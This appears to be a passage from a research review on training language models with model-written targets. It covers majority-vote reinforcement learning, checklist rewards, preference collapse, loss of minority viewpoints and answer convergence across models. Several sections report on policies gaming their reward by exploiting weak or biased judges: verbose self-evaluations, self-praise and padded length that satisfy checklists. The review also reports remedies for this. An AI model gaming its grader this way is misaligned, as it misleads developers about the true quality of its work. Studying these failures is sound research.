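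In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. Across three models and two mathematics benchmarks, the models got worse at 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before.

This damage did not show in average accuracy. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, although the model got worse at 53.8% of the problems. Larger gains on other problems, mostly ones it could already solve some of the time, must have outweighed the losses. On the problems it got worse at or never solved, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first and almost never by the last third of training. Qwen3-4B, which was reliable on most of the problems from the start, got worse at only 0.8% of them.

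The winning answers change often early in training and then settle. Developers can observe this without knowing the correct answers, and Lin and colleagues use it to decide when to intervene. While a vote is unstable, their method reduces the reward for the winning answer and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested vote has settled, the method skips some of the updates for that problem. The share of problems that Llama got worse at fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. Across four benchmarks, the three models averaged 2 to 5 points more than with ordinary majority-vote training. The paper's headline 54% improvement on AIME 2025 is a relative gain for one model, which rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, or two to three more of the competition's 30 problems.

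### Remedies for checklist training

A stronger judge had the clearest benefit in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. It also reduced the decline in overall quality, which GPT-5.4 rated without a checklist, by roughly half on medical prompts and about four-fifths in science. But a judge has to check every rollout at every step, so price matters. According to Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so they used Claude only for periodic checks.

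Their less resource-intensive remedy, rubric dropout, randomly drops 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. If a policy opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organized", the summary raises its reward only at steps that keep that criterion.

Developers can also add criteria as new faults appear. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, starting from human-written checklists. They had a model compare the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version and turn differences that the checklists didn't cover into new criteria, about eight per prompt.

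| Remedy | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | HealthBench, step 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |
| Dropping about half of the criteria | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Dropping about half of the criteria | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Giving more weight to criteria on which rollouts differ | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 27.0 |
| Adding criteria during training | AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4 | 55.0 |
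| Adding criteria during training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 30.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the policy's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. Reweighting did worse than no remedy, perhaps because it puts the most pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. Most of the gain from adding criteria disappeared after adjusting for length.

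Stopping training at the right time would have worked better than dropout on ResearchQA. Without any remedy, the policy peaked at 67.5%, ten points above its late-training average with dropout. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the weak judge's score keeps rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no judge. At each check, the policy writes answers with the checklist in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how much less probable the same policy finds each answer without the checklist:

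$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)\big] \text{ per token}$$

where $C$ is the checklist. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the policy is learning to write without the checklist as it would with it. In all four runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. But the panel's score also comes from the checklist. With the strong judge, both kept improving until near the end of training, so this signal gave no warning that the answers were becoming long and less accurate.

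Penalties address such faults directly, but only if developers think to add them. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, added criteria against known tricks after policies had learned to fool the judge with verbose evaluations of their own answers. The full method, which also includes a judge fine-tuned on human gradings, improved Llama 4 Maverick by 6.7 points on the paper's own instruction-following test. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty checklists before training begins.

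A penalty works only if the judge detects the fault. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It detected 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A program that counts words would be a safer way to enforce a length limit.

### Human-written checklists

Policies exploit human-written checklists too, although the direct evidence is thinner. Physicians gave more weight to avoiding faults in HealthBench, 22.5% compared with 8.6% in RubricHub, but criteria for including something still made up 76.1%. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench prompts, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts with the physicians' checklists but preferred the original on 57% without them, excluding ties. The corresponding figures for model-written checklists were 86%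 and 82%, a much larger disagreement. However, the policy had trained on model-written checklists in both cases, so the comparison shows how physicians' lists score such answers, not what training on them would do.

Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on human-written checklists. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 30.0% to 46.4%, but its length-adjusted rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%, so by this measure the whole gain came from longer answers. Training on model-written checklists raised the unadjusted rate to 39.5% and left the adjusted rate at 28.2%. The human-written checklists still led to better results on seven of nine measures, including expert science questions, so they did more than make answers longer.

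A physician's checklist doesn't protect against a biased judge. In the experiments with added biases, training Qwen3-4B on HealthBench's own checklists raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4 with the ordinary judge, but lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1 when the judge also rewarded self-praise. The researchers chose that bias and made the bonus large, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

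## What information about human values is lost?

A model-derived target may contain less information about what people want than a human answer would. This concern is separate from reward hacking, which can spoil training even when a checklist describes a good answer fairly well. Information theory supports a narrow version of the concern. The evidence for broader versions is weaker, because few studies of how training changes a model's values or behavior vary only who wrote the targets.

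### The information argument

Suppose the patient with high blood pressure asks whether to start taking a tablet now or to try diet and exercise for three months first. Let $V$ stand for what people value in an answer to this question, $M$ for the model and $x$ for the prompt. The model writes eight answers and merges them into a pseudo-reference, $T$. Only the model, the prompt and the random choices made in sampling went into $T$. A basic theorem called the data-processing inequality then implies that

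$$I(V; T \mid M, x) = 0$$

$I$ is mutual information, measured in bits: the amount by which learning $T$ would reduce someone's uncertainty about $V$ if they already knew everything about $M$ and $x$. The condition matters because someone who could examine the model completely would learn nothing more about patients' concerns by reading the pseudo-reference. A stranger could still learn a lot from it, because the model learned from text that people wrote.

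Most real methods also use something from outside the model, such as written principles or a judge trained on human preferences. If we call this $S$, the limit becomes

$$I(V; T \mid M, x) \le I(V; S \mid M, x)$$

Any information in the target that isn't already in the model or the prompt must therefore come from the principles or the judge. In Compute as Teacher, for example, a frozen copy of the starting model writes the checklist, so new information about people's values can enter only through GPT-4o's verdicts. Forty yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 40 bits. A physician's 100-word answer can carry several hundred, although most of them concern word choice rather than values. A constitution limits the total instead of the amount per prompt, because it contains the same information whether a developer applies it to ten prompts or a million.

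Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, extend the argument to a model that trains repeatedly on its own output:

$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S \mid Z_t)$$

where $X$ is the task, $Z_t$ is the model after round $t$, and $S$ is an outside signal. Without $S$, the last term is zero, so the model's information about the task can stay the same or fall but never rise.

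Li and colleagues trained a judge to decide whether answers met a user's requirements. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation and then learned from its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer answers in every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the answers hadn't changed. They report this from unfinished work and give no figures.

These inequalities give only upper bounds on how much information a human answer adds. A contractor with two minutes to write may add very little.

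### Why a model can still improve

The data-processing inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an army's encrypted messages, which contain a lot of information about its plans but are useless to an enemy who can't decode them. Decoding the messages adds no information but makes them much more useful. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly notes that processing data can make existing information easier for a model to use without violating the inequality.

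Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, apply this idea to training without outside feedback. They start from the observation that models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one. "Sharpening" means training a model to give the answers it would itself score highly. In their simplest version, the score is the log-probability that the original model assigns to the whole answer:

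$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Computing this score for one answer is easy, but finding the highest-scoring of all possible answers can be extremely hard. The researchers therefore sampled 50 answers and kept the highest-scoring one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the usual shortcut of choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers then taught some of the models to produce such answers directly.

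Sharpening works only if the model already gives good answers some of the time and its own scores are related to quality. Perplexity, a similar score averaged over tokens, was a poor guide to quality in Jayalath and colleagues' comparison. *Mind the Gap: Examining the Self-Improvement Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how much models gained from filtering their own answers to grade-school math problems. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's results ranged from a loss of about 6% to a gain of about 2%, depending on how the model checked its answers.

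Training can even help when the targets are wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes training a model on majority votes for 32 math problems, chosen because nearly all the initial votes were incorrect. The model still improved on two separate competition tests. Since the labels offered almost no correct answers to learn from, the gain must have come from making better use of abilities the model already had. The paper suggests that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. But when Wang and colleagues, in their analysis of majority votes, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems where almost every vote was wrong, its answers became nearly unanimous and its accuracy fell to zero.

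Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that computation can create information for a learner with limited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned from the rules and its own practice games to play board games better than any person. They propose a measure of the structure that such a learner can extract from data, but note that it doesn't show whether the structure is useful for a particular task.

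A model can work out some human values from what it already knows, much as it can work out good moves in a board game from the rules, but it has to learn others from people. For example, a model that has learned medicine and a rule against causing harm could work out on its own that it should check for kidney disease before recommending potassium. It couldn't work out, however long it computed, that a particular patient would rather take a tablet every day than give up salty food, because that preference doesn't follow from medical knowledge or the rule.

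### A 60–40 split

Repeated training on a model's own answers can also remove information the model started with. Suppose 60% of people would recommend trying diet and exercise first (answer A), 40% would recommend the tablet (answer B), and both are medically reasonable for this patient. An ideal imitator trained on many people's answers would give A 60% of the time.

Now suppose a developer samples nine answers, takes the majority as the target, and trains until the model reproduces the majority as often as it occurs. If the model gives A with probability $p$, A wins with probability

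$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

For $p = 0.6$ this is about 73%. A second round raises it to 94%, and a third to more than 99.9%. The tablet is now almost never recommended, although two in five people would have recommended it and nobody made a mistake about medicine. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning, in which a reward based on majority votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1.

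Human labels don't prevent this. In common forms of preference training, developers maximize the reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that if a fraction $p$ of people prefer an answer $y$ to one alternative, the ideal result of this training is

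$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. They report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the 60–40 split becomes $1.5^{10}$ to 1, or about 98% for A. An 80–20 split becomes 99.9999%. A single stage of training on accurate human preferences could thus remove more disagreement than two rounds of majority voting.

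The result also depends on the starting model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a starting model that favors one answer 99 to 1. If that answer is the tablet and $\beta$ is 1, the formula gives A a probability of only 1.5%, even though 60% of people prefer it. The paper calls such extreme cases "preference collapse" and reports them in experiments with two small models.

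As a remedy, Slocum and colleagues propose separate weights for the two purposes of the usual penalty, which are to keep the model close to its starting point and to preserve variety in its answers. At one setting, the trained model's answers match the split in people's preferences, apart from the influence of the starting model. In practice, a setting between this and ordinary preference training worked best, because answer quality fell when they increased variety too much.

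Some disagreement is noise. In the preference dataset Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite work that attributes much of this to random error. Where that is the cause, favoring the majority corrects careless labels. But a 60–40 split looks the same in the data whether 40% of people sincerely prefer the tablet or tired raters made mistakes. If the split is real, a model can respect it without answering at random, by telling the patient that both choices are reasonable and explaining why people choose each one.

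### Losing the other side

A model with a strong default could still be useful to the minority if it adopted their view when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training on one side of a disagreement weakens a model's ability to do this. They used 2,953 multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question offers two reasonable actions at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism.

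When GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 were fine-tuned to favor one end of a dimension at a time, they soon chose that end on almost every new question. With more training, they also became worse at choosing the other end when prompted to. The same happened with preference training, and it extended to topics that training had left out. This loss also occurred when the models answered in their own words, but later in training.

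The models increasingly answered incorrectly when asked which of two actions expressed, say, the collectivist view, and their failures were mostly not refusals. After Llama was trained on these recognition questions alone, its ability to recognize both views and to follow either one on request rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default stayed largely the same. The two kinds of prompt were similarly worded, so part of the recovery may be simple transfer between them.

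The researchers chose how one-sided the targets were but did not vary who wrote them. GPT-4 generated the questions and both answers to each, and research students reviewed them. A company that told its human annotators always to favor individual choice would presumably cause the same problem.

Dierking and colleagues also let a developer specify how often each perspective should appear, which they call a pluralism target. They add a penalty for departing from it. For one prompt, the best achievable share of perspective $s$ is then

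$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\lambda}\, q(s)^{\lambda}$$

where $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the share after ordinary preference training, $q$ is the developer's target, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 as the penalty grows. If ordinary training would give A 98% and the target is 60%, then A gets about 90% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 75% at $\lambda = 0.8$. In two small experiments, a practical version moved the model's answers closer to the target on one dimension while rewarding one side of another.

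*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current post-training can make models harder to steer and worse at matching the spread of human answers. Its post-training method improves both, so developers could avoid at least some of this damage by training differently.

### What a checklist may leave out

A physician's reply to the patient can contain things that nobody thought to write down as criteria:

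- A tacit requirement, such as not alarming someone who has just received a diagnosis.
- Priorities, such as spending three sentences on salt and half a sentence on coffee.
- A decision to refuse, or to ask what else the patient takes before recommending anything.
- A voice or dialect that the patient would recognize as that of a local doctor.
- An honest admission that doctors disagree.

RubricBench provides the best evidence on tacit requirements and the need to refuse or ask a question, both of which models' checklists often missed. But it compares checklists only with other checklists, so it doesn't show how much a complete human answer would have added.

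The evidence on whether people and models prioritize criteria differently is indirect. HealthBench's physicians gave more weight to avoiding faults than the models behind RubricHub did, but the two sets of criteria cover different prompts and came from different procedures. Neither set shows how people would trade one criterion against another. A direct test would have people and models rank the same criteria for the same prompts.

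A model also may not learn all the information in its training data. Gunjal and colleagues found that a medical model trained to imitate experts' answers did worse than one trained using checklists made from reference answers. The experts' answers may have contained everything on the list above, but in a form the model couldn't use.

### Fluency and voice

Results from a study of Norwegian favor model-written text. Many languages have too few human-written answers for training, so developers often translate English ones by machine. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, compared training on such translations with a method that never uses them for training. Both versions started from NorMistral 11B, a base model already trained on a large amount of Norwegian text.

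One version of the model was fine-tuned on machine translations of human-written English answers. The other first learned the chat format from 1,000 English examples, then wrote its own Norwegian answers and learned from a judge's scores. Five native speakers compared the fluency of the two versions' answers to 100 prompts. The version that learned from its own answers won 67.5% of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. About a third were ties.

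The judge, Mistral Nemo, wrote poor Norwegian and lost to the trained model in 92% of comparisons. Across eight judges, a judge's fluency had almost no relation to that of the model it trained (a correlation of 0.07). The trained model's fluency seems to have come from Norwegian text in pretraining, and the method only preserved it. Training on translated answers, even just in the short first stage, lowered an automatic fluency score from 94.2 to 91.0.

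This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the target, because the human answers were machine-translated and no version of the model was trained on answers written by Norwegians. The judge could also read the human English answers while scoring, so people contributed to both versions. The result shows that a model's own fluent text can be better to train on than a poor translation of human text. The study also has little to do with regional dialect or personal voice, since Bokmål is one of two official written standards of Norwegian. None of the comparisons of human and model-made targets described so far tested for either.

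### Are trained models less like people?

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments on topics such as risky choices, memory and moral judgment. A model reads the transcript of a person's session and assigns a probability to each response the person gave, with higher probabilities indicating a better match.

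In almost every comparison, base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Within the Qwen family, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-training also made the models' top choices match people's less often. Greater certainty alone would not have changed how often they matched, so it can't be the whole explanation.

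The study doesn't establish whether model-written targets, which spread over the same years, are to blame. It compares models before and after all of post-training, and newer recipes also include far more reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. An experiment could isolate the effect of who wrote the answers by training one base model twice on the same prompts, once with human answers and once with model-written ones, and testing both versions on Psych-201.

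One result does suggest that the content of the targets matters. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people's responses better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it hadn't trained on, so post-training doesn't have to make models less human-like. But Centaur was trained on people's actual choices, including their mistakes, whereas a physician writing an ideal answer for a patient tries to leave mistakes out.

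Binz and colleagues also gave the models participants' age, nationality, education and other details. This barely changed the predictions, so a developer probably can't recover individual differences just by describing the person in the prompt.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found a more mixed pattern when they compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Telling the models to play selfishly or emotionally made no real difference.

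In predicting behavior in one-shot games, the trained models won about four times as often as the base models, and they also predicted choices between lotteries better. The researchers suggest that training moves a model toward what people approve of, which predicts behavior well in simple situations but badly once players retaliate or build a reputation. This shift may be an improvement for an assistant, since few patients want advice modeled on how people with high blood pressure actually eat. The study doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the targets.

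### What counts as reasonable

Law offers a cleaner test of judgment because many legal rules depend on what is "reasonable" without giving a number. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models for numerical answers to 25 such questions. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal amount. Each model answered each question 20 times.

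The models' typical answers mostly fell within the range of human ones. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers varied less. For example, when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home, nearly every model's answer was 24. On a few questions, including lawyers' fees, the models' answers varied more than people's.

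The researchers also noticed that the models seemed more favorable to governments and companies. The table shows median answers to the questions they cite.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 |
| Wait for a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
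| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on working for an employer's competitors (months) | 6 | 12 |

According to the paper, no typical model answer is "wildly divergent" from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with a model answer of 90 days and a human answer of 10. But the models' answers may reflect the law. US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, and 24 hours' notice is a common rule for landlords. The prompt asked for a "legally reasonable" amount, so a lawyer might have given the same answers. If so, part of the difference comes from legal knowledge rather than a loss of human values.

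Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men and of white, older and more educated respondents. For example, the average similarity was 0.706 for people with at least a bachelor's degree and 0.687 for everyone else. The participants came from Prolific, where many people use chatbots to answer surveys, so the study may understate how much people and models differ.

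Patel and colleagues tested only finished chat models, not base models, and had no control over the models' training data. Their study therefore can't show whether the narrow range of answers came from model-written targets, human annotators or pretraining.

### Whose values the human answers carried

The case for human answers is weaker if the humans were never representative. InstructGPT learned from 40 contractors who followed OpenAI's instructions. If a company tells every annotator to recommend diet and exercise before tablets, the 60–40 split disappears before training begins. Each prompt also usually gets only one written answer, so the data don't record who would have disagreed.

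A base model has learned from the writing of far more people than any annotation team includes. In the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, the models could take either side of most questions before the one-sided training. A target that draws carefully on this range might represent minority views better than one contractor's answer would, but majority voting is about the worst way to produce such a target because it discards minority answers.

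Once the company publishes its written principles, outsiders can also argue about them. A patients' group could object to a rule that the model always recommend lifestyle changes first, but it would never learn of the same tendency in thousands of unpublished answers. But the company still decides whether to change the rule, and it relies on a model to interpret "first" for a patient who has already tried dieting twice.

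A pluralism target would make the treatment of disagreement equally open to debate, but someone has to choose how often the model should give each answer. A survey could supply those proportions for the choice between tablets and diet, but most prompts have no survey. On some questions, a developer shouldn't match the split in opinion. If 40% of people believed that salt has no effect on blood pressure, the patient would still need the correct answer every time.

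## Do models converge on one idea of a good answer?

The patient with high blood pressure might doubt one chatbot's advice and ask two others. The extra opinions are worth little if all three models have learned the same idea of a good answer. Convergence means that different samples or different models give nearly the same answer to a question that has many good answers.

The worry about model-derived targets combines three claims: models give similar answers, judges reward the similarity, and training on these targets causes the similarity. There is good evidence that models give similar answers, at least for very short answers. Judges tend to prefer model-written text, though partly for good reasons. The third claim is the weakest, because base models already lean toward many of the same answers.

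### How similar the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' prompts, and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of pairs, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Among the 25 models the paper covers in detail, the similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 on average, depending on the pair. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

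Randomly paired answers had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but those pairs mostly answered different requests. Any two sensible replies to the same question about blood pressure share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as metaphors likening time to a river and to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had similarities above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. The comparable figure in *Artificial Hivemind* is 61%. The effect is real, but much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

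They also checked the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, where metaphors about time seemed to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. When a model labeled 2,150 of the original answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% had anything to do with weaving, so the answers look even more alike than the paper described. However, time was an unusually favorable example of this similarity, because its answers were among the least varied of 12 topics.

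Neither paper compares the models' answers with human ones. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might converge on that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that models had written most of them.

For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each request eight times. A program then counted exact matches, so the study needed no embeddings. It also includes a human comparison. When the request was just to pick a word, 46% of the models' answers were "serendipity".

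For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with American undergraduates whom psychologists had asked to list examples around 2004. Parikh counted only each student's first example.

| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving the most common answer, average of 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Named oak as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Named orange as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Named doctor as an occupation | 32% | 33% |
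| Share giving the most common answer, one vote per model, 14 categories | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of different answers, one vote per model, 14 categories | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States, their own country, and the models almost never did. The comparison isn't exact, because the students knew they would be listing several examples. But a broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

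Word frequency doesn't explain the models' choices. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet carrot made up 92% of the vegetables the models named and potato less than 1%. The models' top answer was also the word most common in general use among their answers in only 14 of the 96 categories.

Models still tend to give similar answers when asked for something original. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by telling models to avoid clichés or to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest prompts, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

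### Do judges reward similarity?

Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. They report that model judges and reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that divided people, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. This mismatch is a weakness in a training signal, but it doesn't show that model judges reward similar answers. Some of the mismatch would occur with any judge, because there is hardly a majority view to match when people split 13 to 12.

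There is better evidence that judges prefer text written by models. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had two Llama 3.1 models choose between summaries of 100 news articles. The summaries came from the judge's own model, three other models of similar size, and people. The researchers repeated the test after fine-tuning the judges on different answers to the same general questions. The table shows the average preference for each type of summary across all its comparisons, where 50% means no preference.

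| Answers used to fine-tune the judge | 8B judge: Llama's summaries | 8B judge: human summaries | 70B judge: Llama's summaries | 70B judge: human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% | 80% | 0% |
| One model's | 72% | 21% | 76% | 1% |
| Several models' | 68% | 25% | 72% | 1% |
| People's | 49% | 51% | 64% | 10% |

The human summaries were the CNN/Daily Mail bullet points, which human raters have also ranked below a good model's summaries. Preferring the models' versions is therefore partly correct, but a score of 0% is hard to justify on that basis.

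Schaffelder and Gatt say fine-tuning on human answers eliminated the 8B judge's bias. But afterwards that judge gave every source of summaries between 49% and 51%, including the three other models. The judge may have lost the ability to tell good summaries from bad ones.

The judge's preferences also depend on how it is asked. When the untrained 8B judge rated summaries one at a time on a five-point scale, it gave Llama's summaries 3.98, the other models' between 3.83 and 3.90, and the human ones 3.32. It still favored model-written summaries over human ones, but most of its preference for its own model's text had disappeared.

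Schaffelder and Gatt cite earlier research linking this self-preference to low perplexity, meaning that judges tend to favor text that is predictable to them. People seem to have a milder version of this preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that annotators prefer answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. If so, human preference data would also push a policy toward conventional answers.

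A shared judge could make models more alike even if none is trained on another's outputs. If two companies both use GPT-4o to score rollouts, both policies learn to produce answers that GPT-4o scores highly. Two human annotation teams would differ in at least some of their idiosyncrasies. None of the experiments described here measures how much convergence a shared judge causes.

### The case that it starts before fine-tuning

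Parikh tested versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model saved after each training stage. The base model gave the 105 models' most common answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed after that. Since models wrote most of Olmo's fine-tuning answers, the timing alone suggests that training on model-written answers may have caused the rise.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue instead that fine-tuning reveals preferences the base model already has. They also found that answers were very similar after supervised fine-tuning in four Olmo and Tülu models. They then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they would test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still developed a favorite comparison for every topic except hope.

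Next they added one metaphor for each test topic and sampled 100 outputs per topic. The effect depended on how common the comparison already was:

- If it was already the model's favorite, it appeared in 48% to 92% of outputs.
- If it had been the sixth most common, it appeared in 1% to 12%.
- If it was alien to the model, such as "Time is a sandwich", it didn't catch on, and time remained a river in 48% of outputs.

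The alien metaphor for time took hold only after the researchers included it five to seven times.

Base models showed the same tendency without any fine-tuning. When the researchers had them complete a metaphor about time with no added opening, their answers varied and included a rubber band and a worm. But when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's reply might, Llama's base model compared time to a river in 87% of its outputs, and the Olmo and Qwen base models compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

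Parikh's data support this account. Given about six of the most popular answers in each category, the base models ranked the overall favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that share. It seems that base models already often rank the popular answer first but spread their probability over many others, and fine-tuning concentrates it on the popular one.

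### What the author of the target still explains

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their experiment contradicts the second claim, since five to seven copies among roughly a thousand examples did introduce a new favorite. They consider that a lot of repetition, and it would be for a team of contractors who each write in their own way, but a model that writes two million answers can easily repeat an idea at that rate.

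Two examples suggest that they do. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Parikh found that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts to pick a word, while the fine-tuned version produced it in 27 of 198. The word occurs in only 395 of Olmo's 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those examples show a made-up tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity". Parikh stresses that the link between these examples and the model's word choice is a correlation.

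The base models in these experiments may also have been trained on model-written text. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's base model needed less prompting to converge because it was pretrained on more chatbot-like text. The most common comparison sometimes differed between Llama's base model and its fine-tuned versions, so later training must also affect which of several popular answers is most common.

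Claude wrote all the metaphors, so the experiment shows the effect of familiarity rather than authorship. The result would presumably have been the same if a person had written "Time is a river".

The number of people or models writing the training answers may matter more than who they are. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from different versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They measured diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows the change at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

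| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

Think learned from two teacher models, while Instruct's answers came from a wider range of sources. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its figure of −38 means it regained some of the diversity Think had lost. More sources seem to help, although retraining itself may explain part of the recovery. Preference training then removed most of the benefit, and the two models ended up about equally uniform.

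RL-Zero had no imitation or preference training and kept nearly all of its diversity. But it was much less reliable, solving 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

### Human and model answers to the same prompts

A direct test of the third claim requires human-written and model-written answers to the same prompts. Schaffelder and Gatt used Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions and tasks with human-written answers. They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the human answers, on one model's answers, or on answers from four models. The fine-tuned models then answered about 1,500 new prompts.

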